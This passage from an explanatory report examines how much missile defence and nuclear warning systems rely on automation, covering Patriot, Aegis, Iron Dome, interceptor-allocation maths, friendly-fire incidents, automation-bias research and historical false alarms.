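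Much therefore depends on how good an attacker's decoys would be. In 2010 JASON, a panel of scientists that advises the US government, concluded that an attacker with enough time, money and skill could in principle build countermeasures that the defence could not handle at a reasonable cost. The panel added that much remained to be learned about how well they would work in practice, according to Aftergood (2016), in *JASON on BMD Midcourse Discrimination (2010)*. The American Physical Society acknowledges that the details of North Korea's countermeasures are not public and that some decoys might need flight tests. Such tests could give the defence real measurements to train on. But the society thinks an attacker could test other methods unobserved on the ground, and it expects discrimination to remain unsolved even if interceptors become more reliable.

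The history of computing supports the sceptics. The Army Science Board (1989) called midcourse discrimination a key requirement for the defence that the United States was then planning. Processors have since become thousands of times faster, but the requirement is still unmet, so slow computers are unlikely to have been the main obstacle.

Wright reaches the same conclusion about interceptors in orbit, because putting them in space doesn't change what their sensors can measure in midcourse. The consulting company Booz Allen Hamilton, which has proposed such interceptors, agrees that current long-range American defences were not designed for sophisticated decoys. It suggests hitting the missile before it can release them.

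## Which steps of an engagement do machines carry out themselves?

Once a computer has tracked an object and estimated what it is, a person or a machine must still identify it as hostile, rank it against other threats, assign an interceptor, authorise the shot, launch the interceptor, guide it, and assess whether it hit. Computers have guided American interceptors since Nike-Zeus because no person could steer one fast enough. The systems differ mainly in who identifies the target and who authorises the shot.

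### Safeguard: two permissions for a whole battle

Safeguard, which protected missile silos in North Dakota with nuclear-armed interceptors, required only one human action, which was to release the system for use. Its computer identified and tracked the threat, allocated interceptors, calculated the intercept points, and launched and guided the missiles. *SAFEGUARD System* describes the human role as that of "a controller rather than an operator".

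That release began with the president, who had to authorise the use of nuclear weapons. Officers in the combat operations centre inside Cheyenne Mountain, Colorado, then entered the authorisation on special equipment, which sent a coded message to the interceptor site. A second coded system controlled an electromechanical switch in every missile cell. According to *Data Processing System*, the switch broke the firing circuits in its safe position, so a launch order from the computer could not fire the missile. Earlier Army safety systems had relied on the releasing officers being close to the weapon. Safeguard's officers were in another state, and they also had to be able to release the weapon faster than with any earlier system.

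Identifying targets as hostile had its own control. *Ballistic Missile Defense Center*, the Bell history's chapter on the command post in Colorado, lists "Hostile Identification Enable" among the commander's manual actions, and the computer recorded this action separately from the nuclear authority. Having both controls could guard against an unauthorised nuclear explosion and against an authorised system attacking something harmless, such as a satellite.

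During a battle, Safeguard's commander could order the system to hold fire on an individual target, stop engaging it, or force an intercept. If he did nothing, the computer continued. The system therefore needed a human decision only once, at the start (human in the loop), and a human supervised every shot after that (human on the loop).

### Patriot and Aegis: the same machine in several modes

Patriot's automatic mode used engagement logic adapted from Safeguard, as one of the contractor's engineers told Hawley (*Patriot Wars*, 2017). Hawley, an Army psychologist who had worked with Patriot on and off since the late 1970s, thinks the logic suited Safeguard much better. Safeguard was meant for a nuclear war at the edge of space, whereas Patriot operates lower down, where friendly aircraft also fly and a track is easier to misjudge.

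The U.S. Army's *Operations and Training Patriot* (1987) describes how a battery divides the work between its computer and its operators. The computer ranks the most threatening targets in a "to-be-engaged queue". In semiautomatic mode, an operator selects each target, usually from the top of the queue, and presses a button to engage it. In automatic mode, the computer engages the queued targets itself and may move on to the next target if it cannot yet engage the first. One operator starts and monitors engagements, while a second makes sure the battery does not fire at friendly aircraft. Both can override the automatic mode.

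Identification has a separate switch, also with automatic and manual settings. A crew can therefore let the computer determine what is hostile and still keep the decision to fire, but that decision then depends on the computer's identification being correct.

People also make some decisions before the battle, when they start the system and enter the places to defend, the areas where weapons may be used and the criteria for identifying a target. The computer ranks and engages targets using values and weights assigned at that stage. An officer who sets a criterion badly may therefore have more influence on an engagement than the operator who later presses the button.

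After launch, machines carry out nearly every step. The radar steers the original Patriot missile close to its target. The missile then picks up radar energy reflected from the target and sends its measurements to the ground. A computer there calculates corrections and transmits them back to the missile. The operator can still abort the missile in flight.

The US Army has changed its policy on Patriot's automatic mode more than once. When Patriot entered service, Army guidance was not to use the mode, according to Hawley. By 2002 official guidance made it the default. After the 2003 war in Iraq, the Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, judged that a largely automatic protocol would be needed against heavy missile attacks but had been poorly suited to that war, and recommended more operator control. By August 2026 the Army no longer used the mode because of past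 friendly-fire incidents, although the system still had it, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Army's Patriot Air and Missile Defense System* (2026).

Hawley argues that engaging a ballistic missile is too complex and too fast for people to take part directly, and that it needs more automation than the semiautomatic mode provides. The Army's current practice only partly meets this objection. The computer prepares the engagement, and the operator's only decision is whether to fire.

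Aegis, the US Navy's system for ships, has similar modes. The Navy began work on it because its older weapons could not cope with many anti-ship missiles arriving at almost the same time, as Rear Admiral Druggan explains in CSIS's *Maritime Security Dialogue*. Crews program Aegis with "doctrines", rules that the computer applies to every track that meets certain conditions. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (2024), from Georgetown University's CSET, compares these with Patriot's modes. One set of doctrines identifies tracks or removes false ones from the screen. "Auto SM" alerts the crew to threatening targets but leaves the engagement to the crew. "Auto-Special" fires at any threat that meets the set parameters unless a person stops it.

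The Navy and the Army have used these similar machines differently. On an Aegis ship, several sailors work on identifying a track, and they can do so by hand even when the system is in an autonomous mode. CSET concludes that the Navy organised itself to favour human decisions and the Army to favour the system's, at least until the friendly-fire incidents of 2003.

| System and mode | Identifies the target | Ranks the threats | Authorises the shot | Guides the interceptor |
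|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguard | computer, once a person enables it | computer | president releases the system; computer then fires unless stopped | computer |
| Patriot, semiautomatic | computer or operator | computer | operator, for each target | computer |
| Patriot, automatic | computer or operator | computer | computer, unless stopped | computer |
| Aegis, Auto SM | computer or crew | computer | crew, for each target | computer |
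| Aegis, Auto-Special | computer or crew | computer | computer, unless stopped | computer |
| Iron Dome, as usually described | computer | computer | operator | computer and the interceptor's own seeker |

By the mid-2010s, at least 30 countries had defensive systems with a mode in which the computer fires unless someone stops it. These modes are for attacks that might leave a person too little time to respond.

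### Iron Dome: choosing not to fire

Iron Dome's computer predicts where each rocket will land, and the battery normally lets a rocket fall if it is heading for open ground, which saves many interceptors. In most public descriptions, an operator approves the interceptor launch, but some also mention an automatic setting, and Israel does not publish the details.

The prediction is simple because an unguided rocket only coasts after its motor burns out. Suppose the radar finds a rocket 3 km up, climbing at 300 metres per second and moving forward at 400. If air resistance is ignored, the height after t seconds is

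3,000 + 300t − 4.9t²

which reaches zero after about 70 seconds. In that time the rocket travels 400 × 70 = 28,000 metres, so it lands 28 km farther on. An error of 1 metre per second in the forward speed moves the predicted impact by about 70 metres. The real software must also allow for drag and wind, but a good radar can tell a town from the fields beside it, and the prediction improves as the rocket flies on.

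If 70 of 100 rockets are heading for fields, the battery has to engage only 30. The number it can ignore depends on the margin the designers draw around each town. A wide margin wastes interceptors on rockets that would have missed, and a narrow one lets some rockets hit the outskirts. Predicting the landing point also works badly against a missile that can steer, because its present path does not determine where it will land.

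### Which interceptor for which missile?

When many missiles arrive at once, the computer has to divide a limited number of interceptors among them. Engineers call this the weapon-target assignment problem. The aim is to minimise the expected value of what gets through:

minimise Σᵢ Vᵢ × Πⱼ (1 − pᵢⱼ)^xᵢⱼ

Here Vᵢ is the value of what missile i would destroy, and pᵢⱼ is the probability that interceptor j destroys missile i. The number xᵢⱼ is 1 if interceptor j goes to missile i and 0 otherwise, and each interceptor can go to only one missile. The product Π is the probability that the missile survives every interceptor sent at it, and Σ adds up the expected losses. A rocket heading for an empty field has a V of practically zero, so it gets no interceptor.

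A defender has three interceptors, each with a 70 per cent chance of success, to use against two missiles, one threatening something worth 10 and the other something worth 4. Sending all three at the first missile leaves an expected loss of 10 × 0.027 + 4 = 4.27. Sending one at the first and two at the second leaves 3.36. The best choice is two at the first and one at the second, which leaves 10 × 0.09 + 4 × 0.3 = 2.1.

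A computer can check every option in a case this small, but not in a much larger one. With 20 different interceptors and 10 missiles, each interceptor has 11 options, including staying in its launcher, which makes 11²⁰ or about 670 billion billion combinations. Checking a billion per second would take some 21,000 years. The Hungarian method, which quickly matches detections to tracks, does not work here because it needs a score for each pair that can simply be added up, whereas a second interceptor adds less when a first is already going to the same missile. Some programs can solve many fairly large cases exactly, but no known method is fast in every case, and a battery does not have time to find out whether its case will be slow to solve.

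Designers therefore often accept an approximate answer that arrives on time. A simple rule assigns each interceptor in turn to the missile where it reduces the expected loss most. This rule finds the best answer in the example with three interceptors, but it can also go badly wrong. Suppose missile A would cause a loss of 10 and missile B a loss of 9. Interceptor X can hit either with 80 per cent probability, while Y can reach only A, with 70 per cent. The rule sends X at A because that reduces the expected loss most at first. Y then has to go to A as well, B gets through, and the expected loss is 9.6. Sending Y at A and X at B would have halved it, to 4.8. Better programs start from such an answer and try swapping the interceptors' targets until time runs out.

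Even a perfect solution depends on numbers that people supply, such as how much an air base is worth compared with a hospital. The formula also covers only the missiles now in view, so somebody has to decide how many interceptors to keep for the next wave.

### What speed buys

The battery can fire two interceptors at a target almost together, or fire one, check the result, and fire again only if the first missed. If each interceptor has a 70 per cent chance of destroying the target and misses are independent, two shots both miss 9 per cent of the time (0.3 × 0.3), so either method destroys the target 91 per cent of the time. But firing one at a time requires the second interceptor in only 30 per cent of cases, so it uses an average of 1.3 interceptors per target instead of 2, or about 130 instead of 200 against 100 missiles.

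In two flight tests in November 2011, Patriot batteries fired two interceptors at each of three short-range ballistic missiles. DOT&E reported that the first interceptor in each pair hit its target, so firing in pairs used three more interceptors than turned out to be necessary.

Firing interceptors one at a time requires an earlier start. Suppose a missile approaches at 1.5 km per second, an interceptor averages 1 km per second, and the last safe intercept is 10 km from the battery. The second interceptor needs ten seconds to get there, so it must launch while the missile is still 25 km away.

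If assessing the first shot and ordering the second take ten seconds, the missile covers another 15 km in that time. The first intercept must therefore happen at least 40 km out. The first interceptor takes 40 seconds to reach that point, so the battery must launch it when the missile is 100 km away. If assessment and the order take only two seconds, the first intercept can happen at 28 km and the first launch at 70 km.

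Saving eight seconds lets the battery wait until the missile is 30 km closer before opening fire, giving the battery 20 more seconds to detect, track and identify it. A faster computer can save some of those eight seconds. The rest depends on how long the radar must observe the debris to tell a destroyed missile from a damaged one, and on how quickly an operator approves the second shot.

The assessment must also be correct. If the computer classes one miss in ten as a hit, the battery does not fire a second shot at those targets, and the overall chance of success falls from 91 to about 89 per cent. Classing hits as misses wastes interceptors.

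### When both shots fail for the same reason

The figure of 91 per cent is correct only if one miss does not make another more likely. This is a reasonable assumption if a miss comes from a faulty motor in a single interceptor, but it is wrong if both interceptors follow the same bad track, chase the same decoy or run the same faulty software.

Suppose such a shared error occurs in 10 per cent of engagements and makes every interceptor miss. In the other 90 per cent, each shot succeeds independently with a probability of 7/9, or about 78 per cent. A single shot still succeeds 70 per cent of the time overall, so tests with one interceptor per target would show no difference. But the chance of success with two shots is

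0.9 × (1 − (2/9)²) = 0.86

The gap widens as the battery fires more interceptors:

| Interceptors fired | All misses independent | 10% chance of a shared error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 70% |
| 2 | 91% | 86% |
| 3 | 97% | 89% |
| 4 | 99% | 90% |

If there is a 10 per cent chance of a shared error, the chance of success cannot exceed 90 per cent, however many interceptors are fired. For the American defence against intercontinental missiles, this risk would lower the chance of success with four interceptors from the 96 per cent calculated earlier to 88 per cent.

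Checking the result between shots helps only if the check can reveal the error. A radar that has followed the wrong object may well show that the interceptor hit it. A second radar or a different type of interceptor shares fewer errors with the first, so it may help more than two extra shots of the same kind.

### Large salvos from 2024 to 2026

After Iran's attack on Israel in April 2024, the Israeli military announced that the defenders had stopped 99 per cent of the drones and missiles. The American Physical Society's independent estimate is much lower, at 60 to 80 per cent, largely because it covers only ballistic missiles that did not fail on their own. About ten ballistic missiles hit their targets, which was roughly 3 per cent of everything Iran launched but 17 per cent of the ballistic missiles that did not fail. Counting slow drones, many of which aircraft shot down far from Israel,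 raises the official figure but shows little about missile defence.

For the twelve-day war of June 2025, Israel's defence ministry gave a separate rate of 86 per cent for ballistic missiles. This figure is also official, but it is closer to the independent estimate for 2024 because it leaves out the drones.

Letting a missile pass can complicate the count, as a smaller salvo showed. When Iran fired at Al Udeid that month, President Trump announced that the defenders had shot down 13 of 14 missiles and left one alone because it was heading in a harmless direction. In July, after satellite pictures showed damage at the base, the Pentagon confirmed that one missile had hit it. This was presumably the missile the defenders had let pass. If so, either the prediction of its path or Trump's account was wrong, and the public evidence does not show which.

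Results in Ukraine were sometimes much worse. The US Defense Intelligence Agency reported that Ukrainian forces stopped only one of seven ballistic missiles in an attack on 28 June 2025. It linked their difficulties with Patriot to Russian missiles that had begun to manoeuvre instead of following a purely ballistic path. Manoeuvring makes it harder to predict where a missile will be, and therefore where to intercept it, and assigning interceptors faster does not solve that problem.

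These wars are good evidence that computer-directed batteries can handle many missiles within minutes. But the published rates do not separate shots that a person authorised from shots that a computer fired by itself, so the wars provide little evidence about firing without human approval.

The salvos also used up interceptors that factories could not quickly replace. According to the Congressional Research Service, by August 2026 the fighting in Iran and Ukraine had made members of the US Congress interested in the cost, availability and production of Patriot interceptors, and Switzerland was reportedly facing delays of four to five years for the Patriot systems it had ordered. A Patriot launcher holds at most 16 interceptors, enough for eight missiles if they are fired in pairs. If each interceptor had a 70 per cent chance of hitting and a second were fired only after the first missed,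 16 would be enough for about twelve missiles on average.

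## What went wrong when automated defences fired, or failed to fire?

In war, Patriot's computer has searched the wrong patch of sky, an error that makes even a full stock of interceptors useless. It has also mistaken friendly aircraft for missiles, putting them at risk of being shot down. Official investigators later published their findings on both errors.

### Dhahran, 1991: a small error in a clock

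On 25 February 1991, near the end of the first Gulf War, an Iraqi Scud missile hit an American barracks near Dhahran in Saudi Arabia. It killed 28 soldiers and wounded 97 people, and no Patriot fired at it, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Computer Blamed for Patriot Failure*. Six Patriot batteries protected the area. Alpha Battery, which was responsible for the air base, had been running continuously for over 100 hours.

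*Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), a report by Congress's auditors at the GAO, explains the failure. Patriot's radar first searched its whole beam. When it detected something that resembled a Scud, the computer set a "range gate" around the spot where a Scud should appear when the radar next looked. The system treated an object inside the gate as a confirmed Scud and ignored anything outside it.

The computer placed the gate using the missile's velocity and the time of the last detection. Its clock counted tenths of a second as whole numbers, so the software multiplied the count by 0.1 to get seconds. A binary computer cannot store 0.1 exactly, just as a decimal cannot express one third exactly. Patriot's registers held only 24 bits, and the software cut off the remaining digits.

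The errors that GAO lists match a stored value of 209,715 / 2,097,152. For exactly one tenth, the top number would have to be 209,715.2. Each tick of the clock therefore came out too short by

0.2 / 2,097,152 = 0.00000009537 seconds

In 100 hours the clock ticked 3.6 million times, so the error grew to

3,600,000 × 0.00000009537 = 0.3433 seconds

At 2,000 metres per second, a missile covers 687 metres in that time.

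| Hours running | Clock error (seconds) | Shift of the gate (metres) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0034 | 7 |
| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 |
| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 |
| 48 | 0.1648 | 330 |
| 72 | 0.2472 | 494 |
| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 |

The shifts in GAO's table imply a Scud speed of 2,000 metres per second, but elsewhere the report gives 3,750 miles per hour, or about 1,680 metres per second. At the lower speed, the gate would have been off by about 575 metres. The difference hardly matters, because Patriot lost its target once the gate had shifted by half its width, or 137 metres in the table.

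A slow clock alone should have done almost no harm. The computer needs the time between two radar looks, and an error shared by both times cancels when one is subtracted from the other. Over one second, the remaining error would misplace a Scud by about 2 millimetres. The mathematician Robert Skeel explained in *SIAM News* in 1992 that programmers had added a more accurate time conversion to cope with fast ballistic missiles, but had not inserted it everywhere it was needed. The errors did not cancel because the computer was subtracting a time with the old error from a time without it.

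On 11 February, two weeks before the attack, the Army received Israeli data showing that the gate shifted by 20 per cent after eight hours. The shift grew in proportion to time, so Army officials could have worked out by simple multiplication that it would reach the fatal 50 per cent after 20 hours, but they did not. They assumed that nobody ran a battery for that long. Patriot's designers had expected it to defend against aircraft in Europe and to move on after a few hours at each site.

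Programmers released corrected software on 16 February. Five days later, the project office warned Patriot users that "very long run times" could shift the gate, but did not say how long that was. According to The Seattle Times (1991), the software reached Saudi Arabia on 24 February, and GAO found that it reached Dhahran on the 26th, the day after the attack. Until then, the crew could have removed the error by restarting the system every few hours, which took 60 to 90 seconds each time.

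The fault lay in how the software stored numbers and how long the system ran. A much faster processor would still have calculated the wrong position. Requiring an officer to approve each shot would not have helped either, because the battery could not track the missile and so there was no shot to approve. Recording the system's performance could have helped. American commanders had portable data recorders but chose not to connect them because they feared the recorders might shut the system down. Israeli commanders did use recorders, and the data revealed the error.

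### Iraq, 2003: two aircraft classed as missiles

In the 2003 Iraq war, Patriot batteries twice shot down friendly aircraft by mistake. The first was a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait before dawn on 23 March. The main public account is the British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004).

The battery's radar detected a real object and measured its flight correctly. The Tornado had just begun its descent and was flying towards the battery. The computer compared its flight path with the criteria for an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on a radar's transmissions. The Tornado met these criteria, which were very broad because they covered the many types of anti-radiation missile available worldwide, not just those Iraq was likely to have.

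The second test was the "identification friend or foe" (IFF) signal. Military aircraft carry a transponder that sends a coded reply when a ground radar queries it. The Tornado did not reply. Ground crew had found its transponder working before take-off, but the inquiry concluded that it had a fault, most likely a loss of power that triggered no warning in the cockpit. The battery could check the encrypted code, Mode 4, but nobody had loaded the codes for the simpler Mode 1. The inquiry counted the missing codes as a contributory factor, although they could have helped only if the transponder could still reply in Mode 1.

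The Patriot crew saw none of this reasoning. MIT Technology Review describes how the system's screens show the computers' conclusions as icons, and this icon meant an anti-radiation missile was heading straight for the battery. The crew had about one minute to decide. They could see little else of the airspace because their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, and they could reach battalion headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery.

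The missile crew fired on the Tornado, killing both men aboard. They had followed the rules of engagement. They had been trained to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and their training had covered generic threats but not how to recognise a false alarm. The inquiry thought that if they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its path changed.

On 2 April another Patriot battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18 over Iraq and killed the pilot. The Defense Science Board reported that Patriot had classed one of the two aircraft as an anti-radiation missile and the other as a ballistic missile, so the F/A-18 must have been the supposed ballistic missile. Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official, writes in *Army of None* (2018) that the system was in automatic mode, but the crews had kept the launchers on standby as a precaution. He says that when an officer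 ordered the launchers to be made ready, the computer fired without any further command.

Course slides from MIT OpenCourseWare (2004) attribute both shootdowns to the automatic mode. This is probably wrong for the Tornado, the first of the two, because the British inquiry states that the crew launched the missile. Human approval therefore did not prevent the error. It added little because almost everything the crew knew about the target came from the computer.

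The Defense Science Board found three weaknesses behind the accidents, although it warned that it often had too little data to establish exact causes. Mode 4 performed very poorly, as it had in many exercises before the war. Patriot, the Navy's ships and the Air Force's radar aircraft did not share and match their tracks as commanders assumed they did, so a battery could be "very much alone". Patriot's automatic procedures also did not suit that war.

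Some arithmetic supports the third finding. Patriot batteries engaged nine Iraqi ballistic missiles and, wrongly, two friendly aircraft, while coalition aircraft flew 41,000 sorties. That is about one wrong engagement per 20,000 sorties, but 18 per cent of the 11 targets engaged were friendly. In the kind of war that Patriot's procedures were meant for, with say 900 enemy missiles and the same number of friendly flights, the same error rate would have made only 0.2 per cent of the targets friendly. So even if the software were equally accurate in both wars, a crew would have far more reason to doubt it in Iraq.

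### USS Vincennes, 1988: the computer was right

On 3 July 1988 the US cruiser *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. The ship carried Aegis, but people made the identification and the decision to fire. Rear Admiral William Fogarty led the US Navy's investigation, which could compare the crew's statements with the data Aegis had recorded.

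The airliner took off at 10:17 local time from Bandar Abbas airport, which Iran's air force also used. Aegis tracked it climbing steadily inside a civil air corridor while its transponder sent a civilian code. When the ship fired at 10:24, the recordings showed the airliner at about 12,000 feet and still climbing. Yet crew members had been calling out that it was descending and speeding up towards the ship, and one report put it at 7,800 feet.

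The crew also believed they had received a military code linked to Iranian F-14 fighters, but the recordings contain no such code from the airliner. An operator had apparently left the IFF equipment's own range gate on the airport while the airliner flew away from it, and so picked up a military aircraft on the ground.

The *Vincennes* was fighting Iranian gunboats at the time. Captain Will Rogers had about three minutes and 40 seconds from when he first heard that the aircraft might be a threat to when he decided to fire. The investigators thought that crew members, under stress and expecting an attack, had unconsciously distorted the data to fit that expectation.

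The equipment did make the mistake easier. The large screens did not display altitude, and the small readouts gave it only as a number. To tell whether the aircraft was climbing, someone had to remember an earlier number and compare it with the current one. A computer could have made that comparison in a fraction of a millisecond and displayed an upward arrow.

The missile crew that shot down the Tornado over Kuwait trusted a wrong conclusion from the computer, whereas the crew in the Gulf acted against data that were largely right. Automating the detection of the climb might have saved the airliner, but it would not have settled the identification by itself, because military aircraft climb too.

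### Friendly fire in the war with Iran

The war that began on 28 February 2026 soon produced new cases. On 2 March, CENTCOM, the US military's Middle East command, announced in *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) that Kuwaiti air defences had mistakenly shot down three American F-15E fighters during an attack by Iranian aircraft, missiles and drones. All six crew members ejected safely.

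The public evidence does not support attributing these losses to Patriot. Three people familiar with initial reports told the Wall Street Journal that a Kuwaiti F/A-18 fighter might have been responsible, according to The Aviationist's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Allegedly Involved in F-15E Friendly Fire Incident* (2026). If they are right, the losses came from a pilot's error, not from a ground-based battery. In October, the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Aircraft Combat Losses in Operation Epic Fury* (2026) still listed the three aircraft as friendly-fire losses without giving a cause.

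On 9 March, an explosion involving a Patriot interceptor over a residential district of Bahrain injured 32 people. The United States and Bahrain at first blamed an Iranian drone. On 21 March, Bahrain's government acknowledged that a Patriot was involved and said it had intercepted an Iranian drone (Landay, Pell and El Dahan, Reuters, 2026). In *Analysis of Patriot Incident in Bahrain*, Lewis, Duitsman and Lair concluded with moderate-to-high confidence that the interceptor was American-operated, and noted the absence of debris from an Iranian drone. The public accounts don't establish whether the crew or the computer fired the interceptor, or what the screen showed.

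On 4 December the pilot of an American F-16 ejected near the Strait of Hormuz. In a preliminary assessment, CENTCOM blamed "incorrect targeting" by another US aircraft (Slayton, 2026, *F-16 that crashed in Strait of Hormuz went down after ‘incorrect targeting’*). The incident did not involve a ground-based defence. Slayton recalls a closer parallel from December 2024, when the US Navy shot down one of its own F/A-18s over the Red Sea while trying to intercept missiles fired by Yemen's Houthis.

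Mistaken shots still happen when friendly aircraft fly in the same airspace as missiles and drones. But until the investigators publish the sensor data and the computers' outputs, the 2026 cases are not evidence for or against automation.

### Why people miss a machine's errors

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output despite contrary evidence. It can lead a person to follow a wrong recommendation, as the Tornado case suggests, or to overlook a problem because the machine raised no alarm.

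In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick measured how often people missed events that a computer failed to report, and how often they followed its wrong recommendations. Students flew a simulated aircraft while watching several gauges, which were always correct. Half the students also had a computer that announced when something needed attention, and it was very reliable but not perfect. When the computer failed to report an event, the students who had it responded correctly only 59 per cent of the time, compared with 97 per cent for those who had only the gauges. When it recommended something wrong, about two thirds followed it, even though the gauges contradicted it.

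Trained specialists show the effect too. Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) gave 27 radiologists 50 breast X-rays to classify, each with a suggestion that supposedly came from an AI system. The researchers deliberately made 12 of the suggestions wrong. Inexperienced radiologists classified about 80 per cent of the images correctly when the suggestion was right and 20 per cent when it was wrong. For the most experienced group, the figures were 82 and 46 per cent. Experience reduced the bias, but the most experienced group's accuracy still fell by almost half when the suggestion was wrong.

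Horowitz and Kahn studied a task closer to air defence in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024). They asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft, with advice from either a human analyst or an AI system. People with the least experience of AI tended to distrust it. Those with a little knowledge relied on it too much, and this over-reliance levelled off among those who knew more. This suggests that a short course on how a system works could lead its operators to trust it too much. However, the participants were members of the public answering a survey, so the results are weak evidence of how soldiers behave when a missile may be coming at them.

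Consistent reliability makes monitoring harder. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) had people fly a simulator by hand while an automatic system looked after the engines. They noticed 82 per cent of the system's failures when its reliability kept changing, but 33 per cent when it stayed constant. A good missile defence system is like the constant one, because its operators may watch it work properly for months.

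Hawley, the Army psychologist, found the same conditions in Patriot's crews. One general described their work to him as almost 24 hours of boredom followed by a minute of panic. Hawley argues that automation changed the operator's task from controlling the system to supervising it, which is harder to do well. The supervisor has to know when the machine is likely to be wrong. In his account, the Army prepared crews mainly with routine drills that rewarded following the correct procedure, and it often gave the job to soldiers with little experience.

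People also lose skills they no longer use, or never acquire them. The best recent measurement comes from medicine. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied 19 experienced doctors in Poland who had begun to use AI to find growths in the bowel. In examinations without AI, the doctors found growths in 28.4 per cent of patients before AI was introduced and 22.4 per cent afterwards. The researchers compared two periods and did not assign doctors at random, so something else may have caused part of the drop. But the rate fell within a few months, even though the doctors still did some examinations without AI, and a Patriot crew has far fewer chances to practise on real targets.

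### Does automation prevent more errors than it causes?

Defenders of automation can fairly reply that accidents are a biased sample. Investigators write reports about the aircraft that a computer misidentified, but not about the thousands it identified correctly or the mistakes it kept tired operators from making. In 2003, Patriot engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened its assigned areas, and none of them did any damage. The Defense Science Board counted eight of these engagements as successes and the ninth as a probable success. A crew working by hand might have missed some of the missiles.

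The reply may be correct, but testing it would require comparing crews using different levels of automation against the same mixture of missiles, friendly aircraft and equipment faults. The test would have to count the real missiles each crew missed and the friendly aircraft it engaged. It would also have to record every case in which a person corrected the computer or the computer corrected a person, because accident investigations don't cover accidents that were prevented.

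War is unlikely to provide enough cases to show whether manual or automated operation causes fewer mistaken shots. Two mistaken shots in 41,000 sorties are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about one in 170,000 to one in 5,700, by the usual 95 per cent range for rare events. If manual operation would have halved an error rate of one in 20,000, an analyst would need about a million sorties under each arrangement to have a good chance of detecting the difference, and the enemy and the equipment would have to stay the same throughout.

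Nobody has published such data. The American batteries of 1991 kept no internal recordings, and the Defense Science Board's full report on 2003 is classified. Military services may hold better records today, but the public cannot check them. Missile defence has nothing like the medical trials that can compare thousands of patients treated with and without a computer's advice.

Simulator trials could provide part of the answer. The same crews could face identical attacks in manual, semiautomatic and automatic modes, with a few friendly aircraft whose transponders have failed. But a trial needs many errors to measure, so its designers would have to make the computer fail much more often than it does in service. Crews who see a failure every hour stay suspicious, as the experiment with changing reliability showed, so the trial would overstate how well people supervise the computer after months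 without a failure.

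## What happened when warning computers reported attacks that were not there?

False alarms in nuclear warning systems are better documented than most mistaken shots, because the US government has declassified many of its internal memoranda about them. In each of the four best-known cases, the error arose in a different place: a sensor, the data fed to a computer, the messages between command posts, and a program's interpretation of what a satellite had detected.

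### The moon over Greenland, 1960

In 1960 the United States had just built a radar at Thule, Greenland, to detect Soviet missiles flying over the Arctic. On 5 October, echoes from the rising moon caused it to send warnings of a massive attack to NORAD, the joint US-Canadian command that assesses such warnings.

To calculate a distance, a radar has to match each echo with the pulse that produced it. An echo from the moon takes about 2.6 seconds to return, and by then the radar has sent many more pulses. If the pulses are 40 milliseconds apart, each can travel to an object 6,000 km away and back before the next is sent. A radar that matches every echo with the latest pulse therefore places every object within 6,000 km. If the moon is 387,500 km away, which is 64 times 6,000 km plus 3,500 km, it appears to be 3,500 km away.

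Changing the interval between pulses can expose such an echo. At an interval of 41 milliseconds, the moon would seem to jump to 50 km, while a real missile at 3,500 km would still appear at 3,500 km. Wright (2015) writes in *The Moon and Nuclear War* that scientists had a reliable fix within a few weeks.

Accounts of the alarm differ. Wright reports that the signals indicated an attack with 99.9 per cent certainty. Today I Found Out's *That Time the Moon Nearly Started WWIII*, a popular history article, also describes an alarm at the highest level, but adds that the computer placed the objects 3,500 km away and could not predict where they would land. Both could be true if the alarm level depended on the number of detections and predicting the impact required a consistent path. But the article is not very reliable, because it says that radars in Alaska and England failed to confirm the attack,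 and neither was in service in 1960.

Wright notes that some accounts describe a calm check of the system and others a "sense of panic". The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), a collection of declassified documents, gives the calmer version some support, saying that officers quickly recognised the report as false. If a program did calculate 99.9 per cent, it had compared an attack only with the explanations its programmers had thought of, which did not include the moon.

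### A simulated attack on the live screens, 1979

On 9 November 1979, NORAD's screens showed 1,400 Soviet missiles heading for North America, according to a later release by the National Security Archive. The data came from a test of new warning software. The U.S. Space Force describes the test as a simulated world war that was supposed to run on an off-line backup system. The simulated data reached the live system for three minutes, according to the short history *November 9, 1979*.

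Newspapers reported that somebody had loaded the wrong tape. The National Security Archive calls this a distortion, because the test was deliberate and nobody could explain how its data got into the live display. After a four-month investigation, NORAD's commander, Hartinger (1980), reported that his staff could not reproduce the failure. He left open whether a person, a computer or both had caused it.

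In a report attached to Odom's memorandum *NORAD False Alarm* (1979), Defense Secretary Harold Brown explained to President Carter how officers had recognised the mistake. NORAD's display showed over 200 missiles launched from submarines, but the radars were working normally and detected none. The warning satellites showed no launches either. Officers at other command posts received some of this sensor data directly and noticed the contradiction within a minute. A conference of senior officers judged the attack false in less than six minutes.

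In the meantime, ten fighters had taken off, as had the aircraft from which the president would command a nuclear war, although the president was not on board. No nuclear-armed bombers moved.

The alarm also reached Britain. Prime Minister Margaret Thatcher asked how her officers had recognised so quickly that it was suspect. The Ministry of Defence (1979) replied that the screens at the Fylingdales radar in Yorkshire had been clear, and that its staff knew NORAD had just been running an exercise.

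NORAD had asked for a separate test computer before the alarm but was refused the money. Afterwards it built an off-site test centre for $16 million, according to GAO's *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981). Before the centre opened, test data passed as real twice more. On 5 March 1980 a radar's computer matched a simulated target with a real one, and the next day an operator in Australia put a switch in the wrong position. Staff recognised both errors at once, according to the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *NORAD False Events* (1980). Everyone involved in the second test had received 72 hours' notice and was on an open telephone line.

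### Thirty-three minutes on 3 June 1980

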